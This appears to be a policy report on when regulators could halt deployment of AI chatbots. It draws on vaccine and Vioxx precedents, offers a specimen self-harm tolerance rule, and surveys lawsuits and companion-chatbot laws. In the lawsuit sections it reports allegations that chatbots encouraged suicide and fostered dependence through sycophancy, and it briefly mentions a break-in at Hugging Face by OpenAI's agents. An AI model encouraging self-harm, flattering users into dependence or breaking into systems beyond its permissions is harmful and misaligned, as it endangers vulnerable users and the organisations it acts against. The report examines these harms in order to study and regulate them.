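Suppose criminals' use of AI raised attempted unauthorised fraud by 10%, to £2.4 billion, while banks' use of AI raised the share they stopped from 65% to 70%. Losses would be £720 million. Without AI on either side, criminals would have attempted £2.18 billion and stolen 35% of it, or £764 million. AI would have reduced losses by £44 million overall, even though the extra attempts cost victims £65 million. Banks find it much harder to stop a payment that the customer wants to make, so this offset is probably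 smaller for investment and romance scams.

A regulator deciding whether to halt a particular chatbot should weigh its harms against only the benefits that the halt would remove. Banks' fraud detection systems would mostly keep working if a company withdrew a chatbot, so their benefits are not a reason to keep the chatbot available. In cybersecurity, the harm and the benefit are harder to separate, because a model that can find a flaw for an attacker can find the same flaw for a defender. Withdrawing the model from everyone could slow repairs as well as attacks. Giving defenders access first would avoid some of that delay to repairs, as long as they used the time to fix flaws.

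### Which could support a trigger

Fraud has the better loss statistics but is the weaker basis for a halt. Even if officials could show that AI was necessary for $1 billion of fraud, a halt would do little to stop criminals who use many models or run their own. Milder measures also seem to work, judging by the fall in British impersonation scams. UK Finance wants the law to require online marketplaces to verify sellers and offer secure payment, which would address purchase scams whether or not the criminals used AI.

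A fraud tolerance could still trigger an investigation or stricter duties for banks and online platforms, but only if someone kept a single reliable count. At least 13 US federal agencies work against scams, each largely independently, according to testimony from Congress's audit office, the GAO (*Government-wide Strategy Expeditiously Needed to Counter Scams*, 2026). British banks already record where a scam began, so they could also ask victims whether they had dealt with a suspected fake voice or video. Their answers would be a more reliable measure of AI's presence than stray references in complaints, but wouldn't show whether the scam depended on AI.

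Statistics on cyber losses are much worse than those on fraud, but an attack that exploits a flaw shared by many organisations offers a stronger case for a halt. Investigators may be able to trace the attack to one model, particularly if the model ran on its developer's servers and the developer kept records. They could then test whether older models can find and exploit the same flaw. If none can, AI's contribution is much clearer than in a typical fraud, and halting that model's deployment could give organisations time to fix the flaw. The case would be far weaker if the attackers had used a model they could download.

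## Products stopped by cumulative evidence, and what an AI trigger would need

Nobody yet knows how much fraud or self-harm AI causes, but health authorities have sometimes stopped medical products while the evidence was still inconclusive. The cases of two vaccines and a painkiller show what makes this possible and how long it can take.

### RotaShield: a halt before proof

American infants began receiving RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, in the autumn of 1998. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea, and at the time it put about 50,000 American children in hospital each year and killed 20 to 40. By July 1999, the national database of suspected vaccine side effects, VAERS, had received reports of 15 vaccinated infants with intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. At least eight needed surgery, and all recovered.

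Infants also develop intussusception without the vaccine. *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gives a baseline of 51 cases per 100,000 infants a year, based on New York hospital records from before the vaccine's approval. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, so 14 to 16 infants would have developed the condition by chance in the week after a dose. VAERS had 11 such cases, so the reports showed no excess.

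CDC officials knew that doctors report only some side effects, so they also looked at hospital data. At a California health provider, intussusception was 5.7 times as common in the week after vaccination as among unvaccinated infants. That figure was based on one vaccinated infant with the condition, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 50. In Minnesota, 5 of the 18 infants with the condition had received the vaccine, all within the previous two weeks. The rate in the week after a dose was similar in the two places, but neither study was large enough to rule out chance.

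The CDC nevertheless recommended in July that doctors postpone vaccination. It pointed out that the three sources were consistent, that better data would arrive within months, and that the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country. Waiting would therefore do little harm. The manufacturer, Wyeth, stopped distributing the vaccine and withdrew it in October after larger investigations confirmed the link. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* estimates the added risk at one or two cases per 10,000 infants vaccinated.

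The permanent withdrawal is harder to defend than the summer pause. Vaccinating all of the roughly 4 million babies born in the United States each year would have caused 400 to 800 extra cases of intussusception. But the vaccine had prevented almost all rotavirus hospitalisations in trials, so it could have kept far more children out of hospital than it put there. CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* acknowledges that the decision might not suit countries where rotavirus was a greater burden. American infants then had no rotavirus vaccine until 2006.

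### Johnson & Johnson: a ten-day pause

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine on 27 February 2021. By 12 April, Americans had received 6.86 million doses, and the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) had received reports of six women aged 18 to 48 with a rare combination of symptoms. They had clots in the veins that drain the brain, but few platelets, the blood cells that normally form clots. One of them died.

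The CDC and FDA recommended a pause the next day. Schuchat and Marks (2021), in *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine*, explained that acting so early would give doctors time to learn how to recognise and treat the condition. Doctors usually treat clots with heparin, which could be dangerous for these patients.

The six cases were also more than chance would explain. About 1.4 million doses had gone to women aged 20 to 50. *Reports of cerebral venous sinus thrombosis with thrombocytopenia after Janssen COVID-19 vaccine* (Shimabukuro, 2021) calculated that 0.4 to 1.6 of these women would have had such a clot anyway, so six cases were about 4 to 15 times the expected number. This ratio is slightly too high because the youngest patient was 18, outside the age group. But the baseline also included clots in people with normal platelets, and clots combined with low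 platelets are much rarer. *Incidence of sinus thrombosis with thrombocytopenia*, a Finnish study, found 0.18 such cases per million people in 28 days, which would mean about 1.2 cases among all 6.86 million recipients.

A comparison with other vaccines made chance an even less plausible explanation. Americans had received 182 million doses of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, with no reports of the combination in VAERS. At Johnson & Johnson's rate, there would have been about 160.

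The pause ended on 23 April, although cases had by then risen to 15, with three deaths. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) explains the decision with a CDC estimate that six more months of vaccination would cause 26 cases but prevent between 586 and 1,435 deaths from COVID-19. Restricting the vaccine to people aged 50 and over would have cut the expected cases to two but prevented only 54 to 257 deaths. The CDC's advisers voted 10–4 to resume vaccinating all adults, with a warning about clots. The four who voted against wanted stronger language about the risk to younger women.

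Public confidence was slower to return. The share of people willing to take the vaccine fell from 49% before the pause to 19% a week into it. In May 2022 the FDA restricted the vaccine to adults who could not or would not take another one. By then it had confirmed 60 cases and nine deaths (Farizo, Nair and Marks, 2022, *CBER recommendation to revise the Emergency Use Authorization*). The risk per dose was higher than officials had first thought, and they also considered that other vaccines were now widely available.

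### Vioxx: a common disease and a slow response

Vioxx (rofecoxib) was a painkiller often taken for arthritis. More than 80 million people worldwide used it between May 1999 and September 2004, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026). The drug raised the risk of heart attacks, which are so common among older people that a doctor had little reason to suspect a painkiller.

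The first prominent warning came in 2000, from a trial in which 0.5% of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck, which made Vioxx, argued that naproxen had protected the patients taking it. Vioxx's label did not mention the heart risk until April 2002, as *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* recounts. Graham (2004), in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, told the US Senate that the new label had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

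Merck voluntarily withdrew Vioxx because of a trial meant to test whether the drug prevented bowel polyps. In the trial, 2,600 patients took either Vioxx or a placebo, according to *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)*. *Effects of Chronic Pain Medications on Cardiovascular Health* reports 1.5 heart attacks and strokes per 100 patient-years on Vioxx and 0.78 on the placebo, a relative risk of 1.92. At that ratio, about 48% of the heart attacks and strokes among Vioxx patients would be attributable to the drug. A patient with no other evidence would therefore narrowly fail the test some courts apply, which requires a doubling of risk.

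Graham, a safety scientist at the FDA, used patient records to estimate that Vioxx had led to nearly 28,000 excess heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. Using the risks found in Merck's own trials, he estimated 88,000 to 139,000. His superior disputed these estimates at the hearing (Los Angeles Times, 2004). The published version of Graham's study estimated up to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease, according to FDAnews' *Up To 140,000 Serious Vioxx Cases Found by Controversial Graham Study*. Moslemzadeh and colleagues suggest a possible 1.3 million worldwide. This is probably much too high, because it applies the excess from a trial lasting up to three years to all 80 million users, many of whom took Vioxx for far less time.

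Graham told the senators that the same number of people in airliners would have meant two to four crashes every week for five years. A regulator who ignored that many crashes would soon have lost the job, but the heart attacks were easier to overlook because they happened one at a time, in different hospitals.

The risk was detectable years earlier. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004) pooled the trials available by the end of 2000 and found a relative risk of 2.30 for heart attacks (confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). HealthDay reported a later analysis that used only placebo-controlled trials and dated the statistical evidence to June 2001. Its authors, however, had all consulted for people suing Merck.

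Ordinary medical records might have revealed Vioxx's cardiovascular risk nearly as quickly. Moslemzadeh and colleagues compared British patients' Vioxx use just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patients' earlier use, and found a relative risk of 3.94 within two years of the drug's launch. This figure may be inflated. Prescriptions for a new drug tend to grow, so patients would be more likely to be taking it in the later period even if it were harmless. Similar studies of chatbots would have the same problem. When the researchers instead compared patients with similar patients at the same date, they found a relative risk of 1.46, which took three years of data to detect.

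Graham blamed the FDA's delay partly on its structure, since the office that had approved Vioxx also decided whether to act against it. He also blamed the agency's demand for 95% certainty of harm, which he compared to leaving an umbrella at home unless the chance of rain was at least 95%. The comparison is loose, because a result that just misses statistical significance does not mean a 94% chance that the drug is dangerous. Even so, if the CDC had insisted on statistical significance, it would have had to keep recommending RotaShield that summer.

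### Opioids: vast harm, mostly lawsuits

A large cumulative death toll does not necessarily stop a product, as with opioids. About 645,000 Americans died of overdoses involving opioids between 1999 and 2021. In 2017 the FDA asked the manufacturer of one prescription opioid, Opana ER, to withdraw it, but left most others on sale. States and cities instead sued manufacturers, distributors and pharmacies, and won settlements worth more than $50 billion.

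A halt to prescription opioids would have been difficult. Many patients in severe pain had no equally effective alternative, and many companies sold similar drugs, so withdrawing one brand would have moved some of the harm to another. A large share of the deaths also involved heroin or illegally made fentanyl, which a ban on prescription opioids would not have removed. Halting one AI model would similarly do little to prevent fraud.

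### What made a halt possible

The amount of harm doesn't explain how quickly the three products were stopped, because Vioxx probably harmed the most people yet took by far the longest to stop.

| Product | Delay before harm | Alternatives | Who acted | Time from launch to halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RotaShield | Usually under a week | No other vaccine, but treatment for dehydration | CDC, then Wyeth | About 10 months |
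| Johnson & Johnson vaccine | 6 to 13 days in the first six cases | Two other vaccines | CDC and FDA | About 6 weeks |
| Vioxx | Became clear after 18 months in the decisive trial | Other painkillers | Merck | Over 5 years |

The two vaccines caused rare, sudden illnesses soon after a dose, so the cases stood out. Suicide and fraud are common and can follow months of contact with a chatbot or a criminal, so, like the heart attacks, they stand out less. Chat logs could partly compensate by providing evidence about individual cases. All five of the Johnson & Johnson patients whom doctors tested for an unusual antibody had it, which helped connect their clots to the vaccine. A transcript in which a chatbot encourages suicide is similar evidence, though it can't prove that the person would otherwise have lived.

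Health officials also knew roughly how many people had received each vaccine. AI companies know how many people use their products and for how long, but regulators mostly don't. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry" because the developer has the data and the least incentive to report it.

The vaccine halts were easy to carry out because the CDC only had to change its advice. Most doctors would follow it, and parents could not give their children the vaccine themselves. People can use a chatbot without a professional's approval, so official advice to stop using one would probably have much less effect, and a halt would need an order or the company's consent.

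One advantage of AI is that a developer can often return users to the previous version within days. If that version doesn't have the same fault, it is a better alternative than American parents had in 1999.

None of these halts stopped research on the next product. Other companies kept developing vaccines during the Johnson & Johnson pause, and the CDC called for more research when it stopped recommending RotaShield. The maker of RotaTeq, a later rotavirus vaccine, ran a trial of about 70,000 infants to look for the same bowel problem, while RotaShield's trials had included fewer than 15,000. These cases are therefore precedents for halting deployment, and perhaps for requiring stronger evidence before the next release, but not for halting development.

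### A specimen trigger

Existing financial rules could help. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to combine computer failures that have the same root cause. According to Gomez and colleagues, its thresholds include effects on 100,000 clients or 10% of users. If one faulty update caused six outages that each affected 20,000 different clients, no single outage would reach the 100,000-client threshold, but together they would affect 120,000 clients.

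The Bank of England makes firms set an "impact tolerance", the point at which disruption to an important service becomes intolerable. Gomez and colleagues want similar tolerances for AI. Companies would first agree on standard categories of harm, then monitor those harms continuously instead of publishing occasional studies, and finally set the levels of harm that require a response.

The example below applies these ideas to self-harm linked to one large chatbot. The numbers are illustrative, and a regulator would need real data to set them.

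| Clause | Specimen terms |
|---|---|
| Harm category | Hospital visits for self-harm by people who use the chatbot for at least two hours a day |
| Data source | Hospital records that an independent body matches to the company's accounts |
| Baseline | The visit rate among heavy users divided by the rate among light users, over a fixed two-year period |
| Period | Monthly checks, in monitoring rounds of one year |
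| Clustering | Count each visit once, group visits by model version, and combine products only if they share a model or a known fault |
| Test | A sequential test, adjusted for bias using at least 50 conditions that a chatbot can't cause |
| Tolerance | A 10% rise in the ratio for an investigation and a 20% rise for restrictions, plus a ceiling of 2 on the ratio itself |
| Responses | Investigate, restore the previous version, suspend the product for the group at risk, then suspend it for everyone |
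| Ending the halt | A fix that passes tests, followed by a return to randomly chosen users and then to everyone |

Suppose the chatbot has 10 million heavy users, who make 120 hospital visits per million users each month, and light users make 80, a ratio of 1.5. If an update raised the heavy users' rate to 132, the ratio would rise by 10%, to 1.65, and there would be 120 extra visits a month. Chance alone would usually change the heavy users' monthly total by only about 35, so officials could detect the rise quickly. If a recession raised both groups' rates by 10%, the ratio would stay at 1.5 and would not trigger an alarm.

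The clustering rule excludes the "contextual" causes that Gomez and colleagues also accept, because a company should not lose its product over a cause as general as loneliness. The bias adjustment in the test clause comes from Schuemie and colleagues, who typically use 50 to 100 negative controls.

Some users may deserve more protection. Gomez and colleagues criticise existing severity scales for ignoring whether the victim is a child or already has psychosis. A regulator could set a tolerance of 5% for minors, but figures for smaller groups vary more by chance. With a million heavy users under 18 and the same visit rate, the monthly total would typically change by about 9% through chance alone, so officials would need many months of data to detect a 5% rise.

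### Why the trigger should be a rise

A ratio of 1.5 doesn't show that the chatbot causes self-harm, because distressed people may use it more. But if that tendency stays the same, it can't explain a rise to 1.65. A trigger based on change can therefore work even when nobody knows the true baseline. It also avoids constant alerts about a ratio that is high but stable.

The drawback is that constant harm would never set it off, however large. Suppose the chatbot had caused the whole difference between heavy and light users from its first day. That would be 400 hospital visits a month, or 4,800 a year, and the ratio would never change. A safer competitor that went from causing no visits to 120 a month could face an investigation, while the more dangerous product stayed in use.

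The CDC avoided this problem with RotaShield because its baseline came from infants who had never had the vaccine. Any excess over that baseline counted, even if it had been constant since launch. AI regulators can't easily do the same, since people who avoid chatbots differ from heavy users in too many ways.

At a minimum, the baseline must stay fixed. If officials compared each month only with the previous one, harm could grow by 2% a month without looking abnormal, and would be 27% higher after a year.

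A ceiling works better for harm that is high from the start. Gomez and colleagues say companies should report crossing a set threshold, as well as sudden spikes and sustained increases. But a ceiling on the ratio would be unfair to a chatbot designed for people in crisis, whose users would have a high rate of self-harm even if it saved many of them. In the specimen, a company that exceeded the ceiling would therefore have to test a stronger safeguard on a random half of its heavy users, rather than suspend its product immediately. It would have to adopt the safeguard if hospital visits fell.

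A company could still hide a rise by attracting healthier users. If 2 million people with the light users' rate of 80 became heavy users, the average for heavy users would fall from 120 to about 113, enough to conceal a 6% increase among the original heavy users. Officials would have to track long-standing users separately.

### What each alarm should lead to

A 10% rise should lead only to an investigation, in which officials check whether hospitals have changed how they record self-harm and whether the rise followed a particular update. If the rise did follow an update, the company should restore the previous version even if the link isn't certain, much as the CDC postponed a vaccine that few children needed that summer.

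Suspending the chatbot would require a 20% rise that survived these checks, or a smaller rise that continued after the company restored the old version. The suspension should apply first to the group at greatest risk and expire after 30 days unless officials publish reasons to renew it. Officials should also have to estimate what users would lose, as the CDC's advisers did before allowing the Johnson & Johnson vaccine back. The specimen has no clause that stops the training of new models, because hospital visits linked to the current version are weak evidence about the next one.

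### Ending the halt

The most obvious condition for ending a halt is that the harm has stopped. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers this as one way to decide when countries should relax a limit on training computation. Existing AI systems would probably stay in use under such a limit, so continuing incidents would be a reason not to relax it. Finke regards an absence of incidents as only weak evidence that relaxing the limit would be safe, because more capable systems could behave differently.

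Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause incidents deliberately. One database that Finke cites recorded only 370 incidents in 2025, so a few dozen staged ones would noticeably change the total. Hospital visits would be much harder to fake. Finke ultimately recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. These conditions would have to address preparedness for rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society. If countries could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

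An absence of new harm is even less informative during a deployment halt, because a chatbot that has been switched off can't cause any, whether or not anyone has fixed it. Waiting for reports to stop can also keep a useful product off the market. Reports of clots more than doubled during the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause, partly because illness can appear days after a dose and doctors now knew what to look for. The CDC's advisers ended the pause because they expected the vaccine's benefits to outweigh its harm.

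The specimen requires the company to show that it has fixed the fault, by testing the new version on the kinds of conversation that went wrong. If the suspension simply ended on a set date, the company could wait it out without changing anything.

The company would then restore access for a random half of its heavy users for one month. With about 600 hospital visits expected in each half, officials could reliably detect a difference of roughly 100. They would learn whether the repaired chatbot does more harm than good compared with what people use without it, including other chatbots. If the users who regained access had clearly more visits, the halt would continue.

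## Lawsuits and product changes: what diffuse harms have led to so far

Regulators have not yet adopted a trigger like this for chatbots. Families who believe that a chatbot contributed to a relative's death have sued the company that made it, and US states have begun to sue too. Companies have added safeguards, restricted what minors can do and withdrawn some models. So far, courts have mostly ruled on which cases can go ahead and where, so nearly every account of how a chatbot harmed someone is still an allegation.

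### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after forming a deep attachment to characters on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. Court documents cited in Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* describe his last messages, in which a character encouraged him to "come home" to it.

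Garcia sued Character Technologies (the company behind the app), its founders and Google. Her claims included negligence, deceptive trade practices and strict product liability, according to The Dispatch. Under strict liability, a plaintiff has to show that a defective product caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. The defendants replied that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words as speech.

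Judge Anne Conway let the case go ahead in May 2025. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she ruled the app is a product for the purposes of Garcia's claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app". She was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output is speech "at this stage", according to the Free Speech Center, though she allowed the company to argue that its users have a right to receive that output.

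Under this distinction, a missing age check could be a defect, but an offensive opinion from a character probably couldn't be. Plaintiffs therefore have a good reason to sue over particular features, which a company can usually change without shutting down the product.

Conway did not find that Character.AI had caused Setzer's death, because a judge at this stage assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether she could win if they were, as The Dispatch explains. The allegations never went to trial. The defendants settled with Garcia in January 2026, along with the plaintiffs in four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not immediately available. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*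 (2026).

### The ChatGPT cases

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August, alleging that ChatGPT had deepened his suicidal thinking. Besides damages, they asked the court to require age checks, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about self-harm.

Other families and users soon sued too. In an order of 3 February, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the Superior Court of California brought Raine v. OpenAI and 11 other cases into one coordinated proceeding, No. 5431. The plaintiffs had originally asked to coordinate eight of the 12. Five of those eight concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

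The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT defectively, tested it inadequately and failed to warn people about its risks. They blame features that they believe made users psychologically dependent, such as a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms and a tendency to agree with whatever the user feels. In four of the eight cases they also argue negligence per se, the doctrine that breaking a safety law is itself negligent.

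Five deaths are too few to show that more people died than expected among the 67.7 million weekly US users the plaintiffs cite, so the families will have to rely on evidence from each person's chat logs.

The coordinated proceeding groups cases much like Gomez and colleagues' clustering by root cause. The plaintiffs argued that the cases involve the same version of the same product. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, identifies that version as GPT-4o in its *Case Update*. One judge can therefore decide common questions together, such as what OpenAI knew about GPT-4o before releasing it. But coordination doesn't add up the harms. Each family still has to show that ChatGPT caused that family's loss, and a family that relied on population statistics might have to show that ChatGPT doubled the risk.

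Coordination can also delay the plaintiffs who sued first. The Raines opposed it, while OpenAI supported it. The order paused every case until a coordinating judge took over, so OpenAI no longer needed its separate request for a pause, which the court had been due to hear on 19 February.

Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more cases on 14 October 2026, and the group expects them to join the proceeding, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). One of the new suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026). A day earlier, a mother filed a proposed class action in federal court over OpenAI's collection of children's data.

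Some suits allege harms that have little to do with emotional dependence. The parents of a woman with epilepsy claim that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Counting such cases together with the suicides would raise the total but make it much harder to attribute the harms to one cause, since a fix for sycophancy might do nothing about bad dosing advice.

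Other plaintiffs blame ChatGPT for violence against third parties. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a federal suit about a man who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he ruled on whether the case overlapped too much with the state proceedings, not whether ChatGPT was to blame. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

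One court has ordered something like a deployment halt, though only for a single user. A woman sued OpenAI in April 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had fuelled her ex-boyfriend's delusions about her and that he was using it to harass her. Within about a week, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the ex-boyfriend's account locked until 6 May (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order required little of the company. The judge could act that quickly because an identifiable woman said she was in immediate danger, and only one man would lose the service. In a case about diffuse harm, nobody knows who the next victim will be, and a halt would affect millions of users.

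### What the states allege

Under consumer protection law, a state can argue that a company misled the public by presenting a dangerous product as safe. The state doesn't have to start with a particular victim, so this kind of suit fits diffuse harm better than a wrongful-death claim does. Kentucky sued Character.AI on this basis in January 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* described the complaint as a template that other states could adapt to their own laws.

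Florida followed on 1 June by suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* calls it the first suit by a state against the company. The Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, encouraged suicides, weakened users' critical thinking and got minors addicted. Its ten counts include unfair and deceptive practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance.

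The public nuisance claim comes closest to treating cumulative harm as a wrong in itself. Florida describes a nuisance as something that annoys the community or harms public health, so the state can point to the combined effect on Floridians. It would still have to show that ChatGPT caused that effect.

Florida is seeking penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law. The total depends on what a court counts as one violation, and the same problem arises with "incidents" under SB 53. If a million Floridians saw a misleading safety claim and the court counted each viewing, the maximum would be $10 billion. If the court instead counted 50 misleading advertisements, the maximum would be $500,000, and neither figure would depend on how many people were harmed.

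The state also asks for damages and for orders against misleading claims and against collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. The orders it requests don't specifically include withdrawing ChatGPT or stopping OpenAI from training new models, although its claim that ChatGPT's dangers "outweigh any benefits of having an available AI chatbot" sounds like an argument for withdrawing the product. A judge returned the case from federal court to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

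Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October. They mainly claim that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, and they also accuse it of using children's data without proper consent. The harms they list include suicide, violence, dangerous medical advice and bad tax advice. They also cite the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Bernard and Hendrix note that Iowa brings a separate count over how OpenAI tested autonomous agents. This count is the most closely connected with development, since testing can happen before a product is released.

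The eight states seek financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). These remedies are modest compared with some of the allegations. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that Idaho accuses OpenAI of creating a "plausible threat of civilizational collapse".

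OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wanted policies for the whole industry, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

### Texas asks for outside approval of new models

Texas went further on 23 October. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general wants OpenAI to block minors from ChatGPT and obtain outside approval for any new model. Under the terms Texas seeks, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026), OpenAI could not release a new model to Texans until a court-approved independent evaluator had reviewed its safeguards. Texas is suing under its law against deceptive trade practices and another that protects children online, and seeks penalties of up to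 $10,000 per violation of the first.

If a court agreed, Texas would have two deployment halts, one on ChatGPT for minors and one on each new model until the evaluator approved it. The second halt would apply to every release, whether or not anybody had been hurt. Adults could still use the existing models, which are the ones Texas blames, and OpenAI could still train models and release them elsewhere. An internet connection usually gives a rough location, so OpenAI could identify Texans more easily than foreign nationals, whom Anthropic could not separate from its other customers in June.

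The number of state suits is a poor measure of harm because the ten suits draw on much the same material. The eight states that sued on 14 October share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages. The lawyer Ashley Keller represents both Florida and Texas, and a Texas press release repeats Florida's list of harms almost word for word. Politics may matter too. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued on 14 October are Republicans. Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, was running for the US Senate with the support of Elon Musk, whose chatbot Grok competes with ChatGPT, and Klibanoff notes that Texas had taken no action against Musk. None of this makes the allegations false.

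### The Meta settlement as a model

The states are following an approach that worked against social media companies. In 2023, 42 attorneys general sued Meta over harm to young people on Facebook and Instagram. Meta settled claims from nearly every state in August 2026, during a trial over teenage social media addiction. Fortune puts the settlement at $18 billion. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* says the same legal strategy won $942 million from Meta, a figure that may cover only part of the settlement or come from a different case.

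The states accused Meta, and now accuse OpenAI, of promising safety while designing a product to keep children using it, and of improperly collecting children's data. Meta agreed to add stronger protections for children but kept both platforms running, then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. OpenAI has made much the same appeal by calling for rules that cover the whole industry.

If the suits against OpenAI end the same way, the company will pay a large sum and redesign parts of ChatGPT. The Meta litigation lasted nearly three years. If the OpenAI suits take as long, they will end in 2029, and by then OpenAI will probably have replaced every model the states complain about.

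### Companion-chatbot laws

Legislators have moved faster than the courts. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires companies that operate systems simulating a continuing relationship with the user to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring people to a crisis service. The companion must also remind users that it is not human, at least every three hours in a long conversation. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

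California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, bars a companion chatbot from talking to users unless its operator has a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must suggest a break every three hours, and the operator must take reasonable steps to stop it from producing sexually explicit images. People injured by violations can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

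Both laws contain a small deployment halt, since they bar a company from offering the product without the required procedure. But the halt depends on whether the company has the procedure, regardless of how much harm the product causes. A chatbot linked to 60 deaths could stay available if its operator had done everything the law required.

From July 2027, California operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. This count would be a poor measure of harm, since it would also rise if a company got better at detecting suicidal users.

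In October 2025, on the day he signed SB 243, California Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a much stricter bill that would have allowed companion chatbots to be offered to children only if they were not foreseeably capable of harm such as encouraging suicide. He objected that the bill could end up banning minors from using these products altogether.

### What the companies changed, and why

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI said it would introduce parental controls, and it launched them about five weeks later. Parents could link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable and receive an alert if the system detected a possible crisis. The suit probably sped up work that had already begun. OpenAI could hardly have planned the controls in one day, but the timing suggests that the suit mattered, since the Raines had asked the court for parental controls. OpenAI also said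 that recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises had prompted it to explain its plans.

Political pressure seems to have mattered at least as much as lawsuits in OpenAI's adoption of age prediction. The system estimates whether users are under 18 from how they use ChatGPT, and gives those who appear to be minors a more restricted version. OpenAI announced its plans for the system in September 2025, on the day that Adam Raine's father and Megan Garcia testified to the Senate, and began introducing it widely in January 2026. Prediction is weaker than verification, and Texas still alleges that the free version of ChatGPT has no way to verify age.

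GPT-4o's removal is the clearest example of a product change that followed lawsuits but would probably have happened without them. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, ten days after the court coordinated the suits that blamed it. However, OpenAI had announced the removal before the court's order and gave a commercial reason, that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It had also tried to retire the model in August 2025, more than two weeks before the Raines sued, then restored it for paying users who missed it. The suits may still have made OpenAI more willing to remove the model. Plaintiffs blamed GPT-4o for creating dependence, and some users' attachment to it made it harder to withdraw.

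Character.AI made the largest change. In late October 2025 it announced that users under 18 could no longer have open-ended conversations with its characters once the change took effect, and it completed the change the following month. The company thus voluntarily halted deployment of the app's main feature for an entire age group, after diffuse harm rather than a single catastrophe. It did not attribute the decision to the Garcia suit. Duffy quotes the company as referring to "questions that have been raised" about how teenagers use the technology and how they should use it.

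The suit had been running for a year by then, so it can't easily explain why Character.AI acted that month. New pressures had appeared. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots and children in September, and in October senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. Character.AI may have expected to lose its younger users anyway, and acting first let it choose how that happened.

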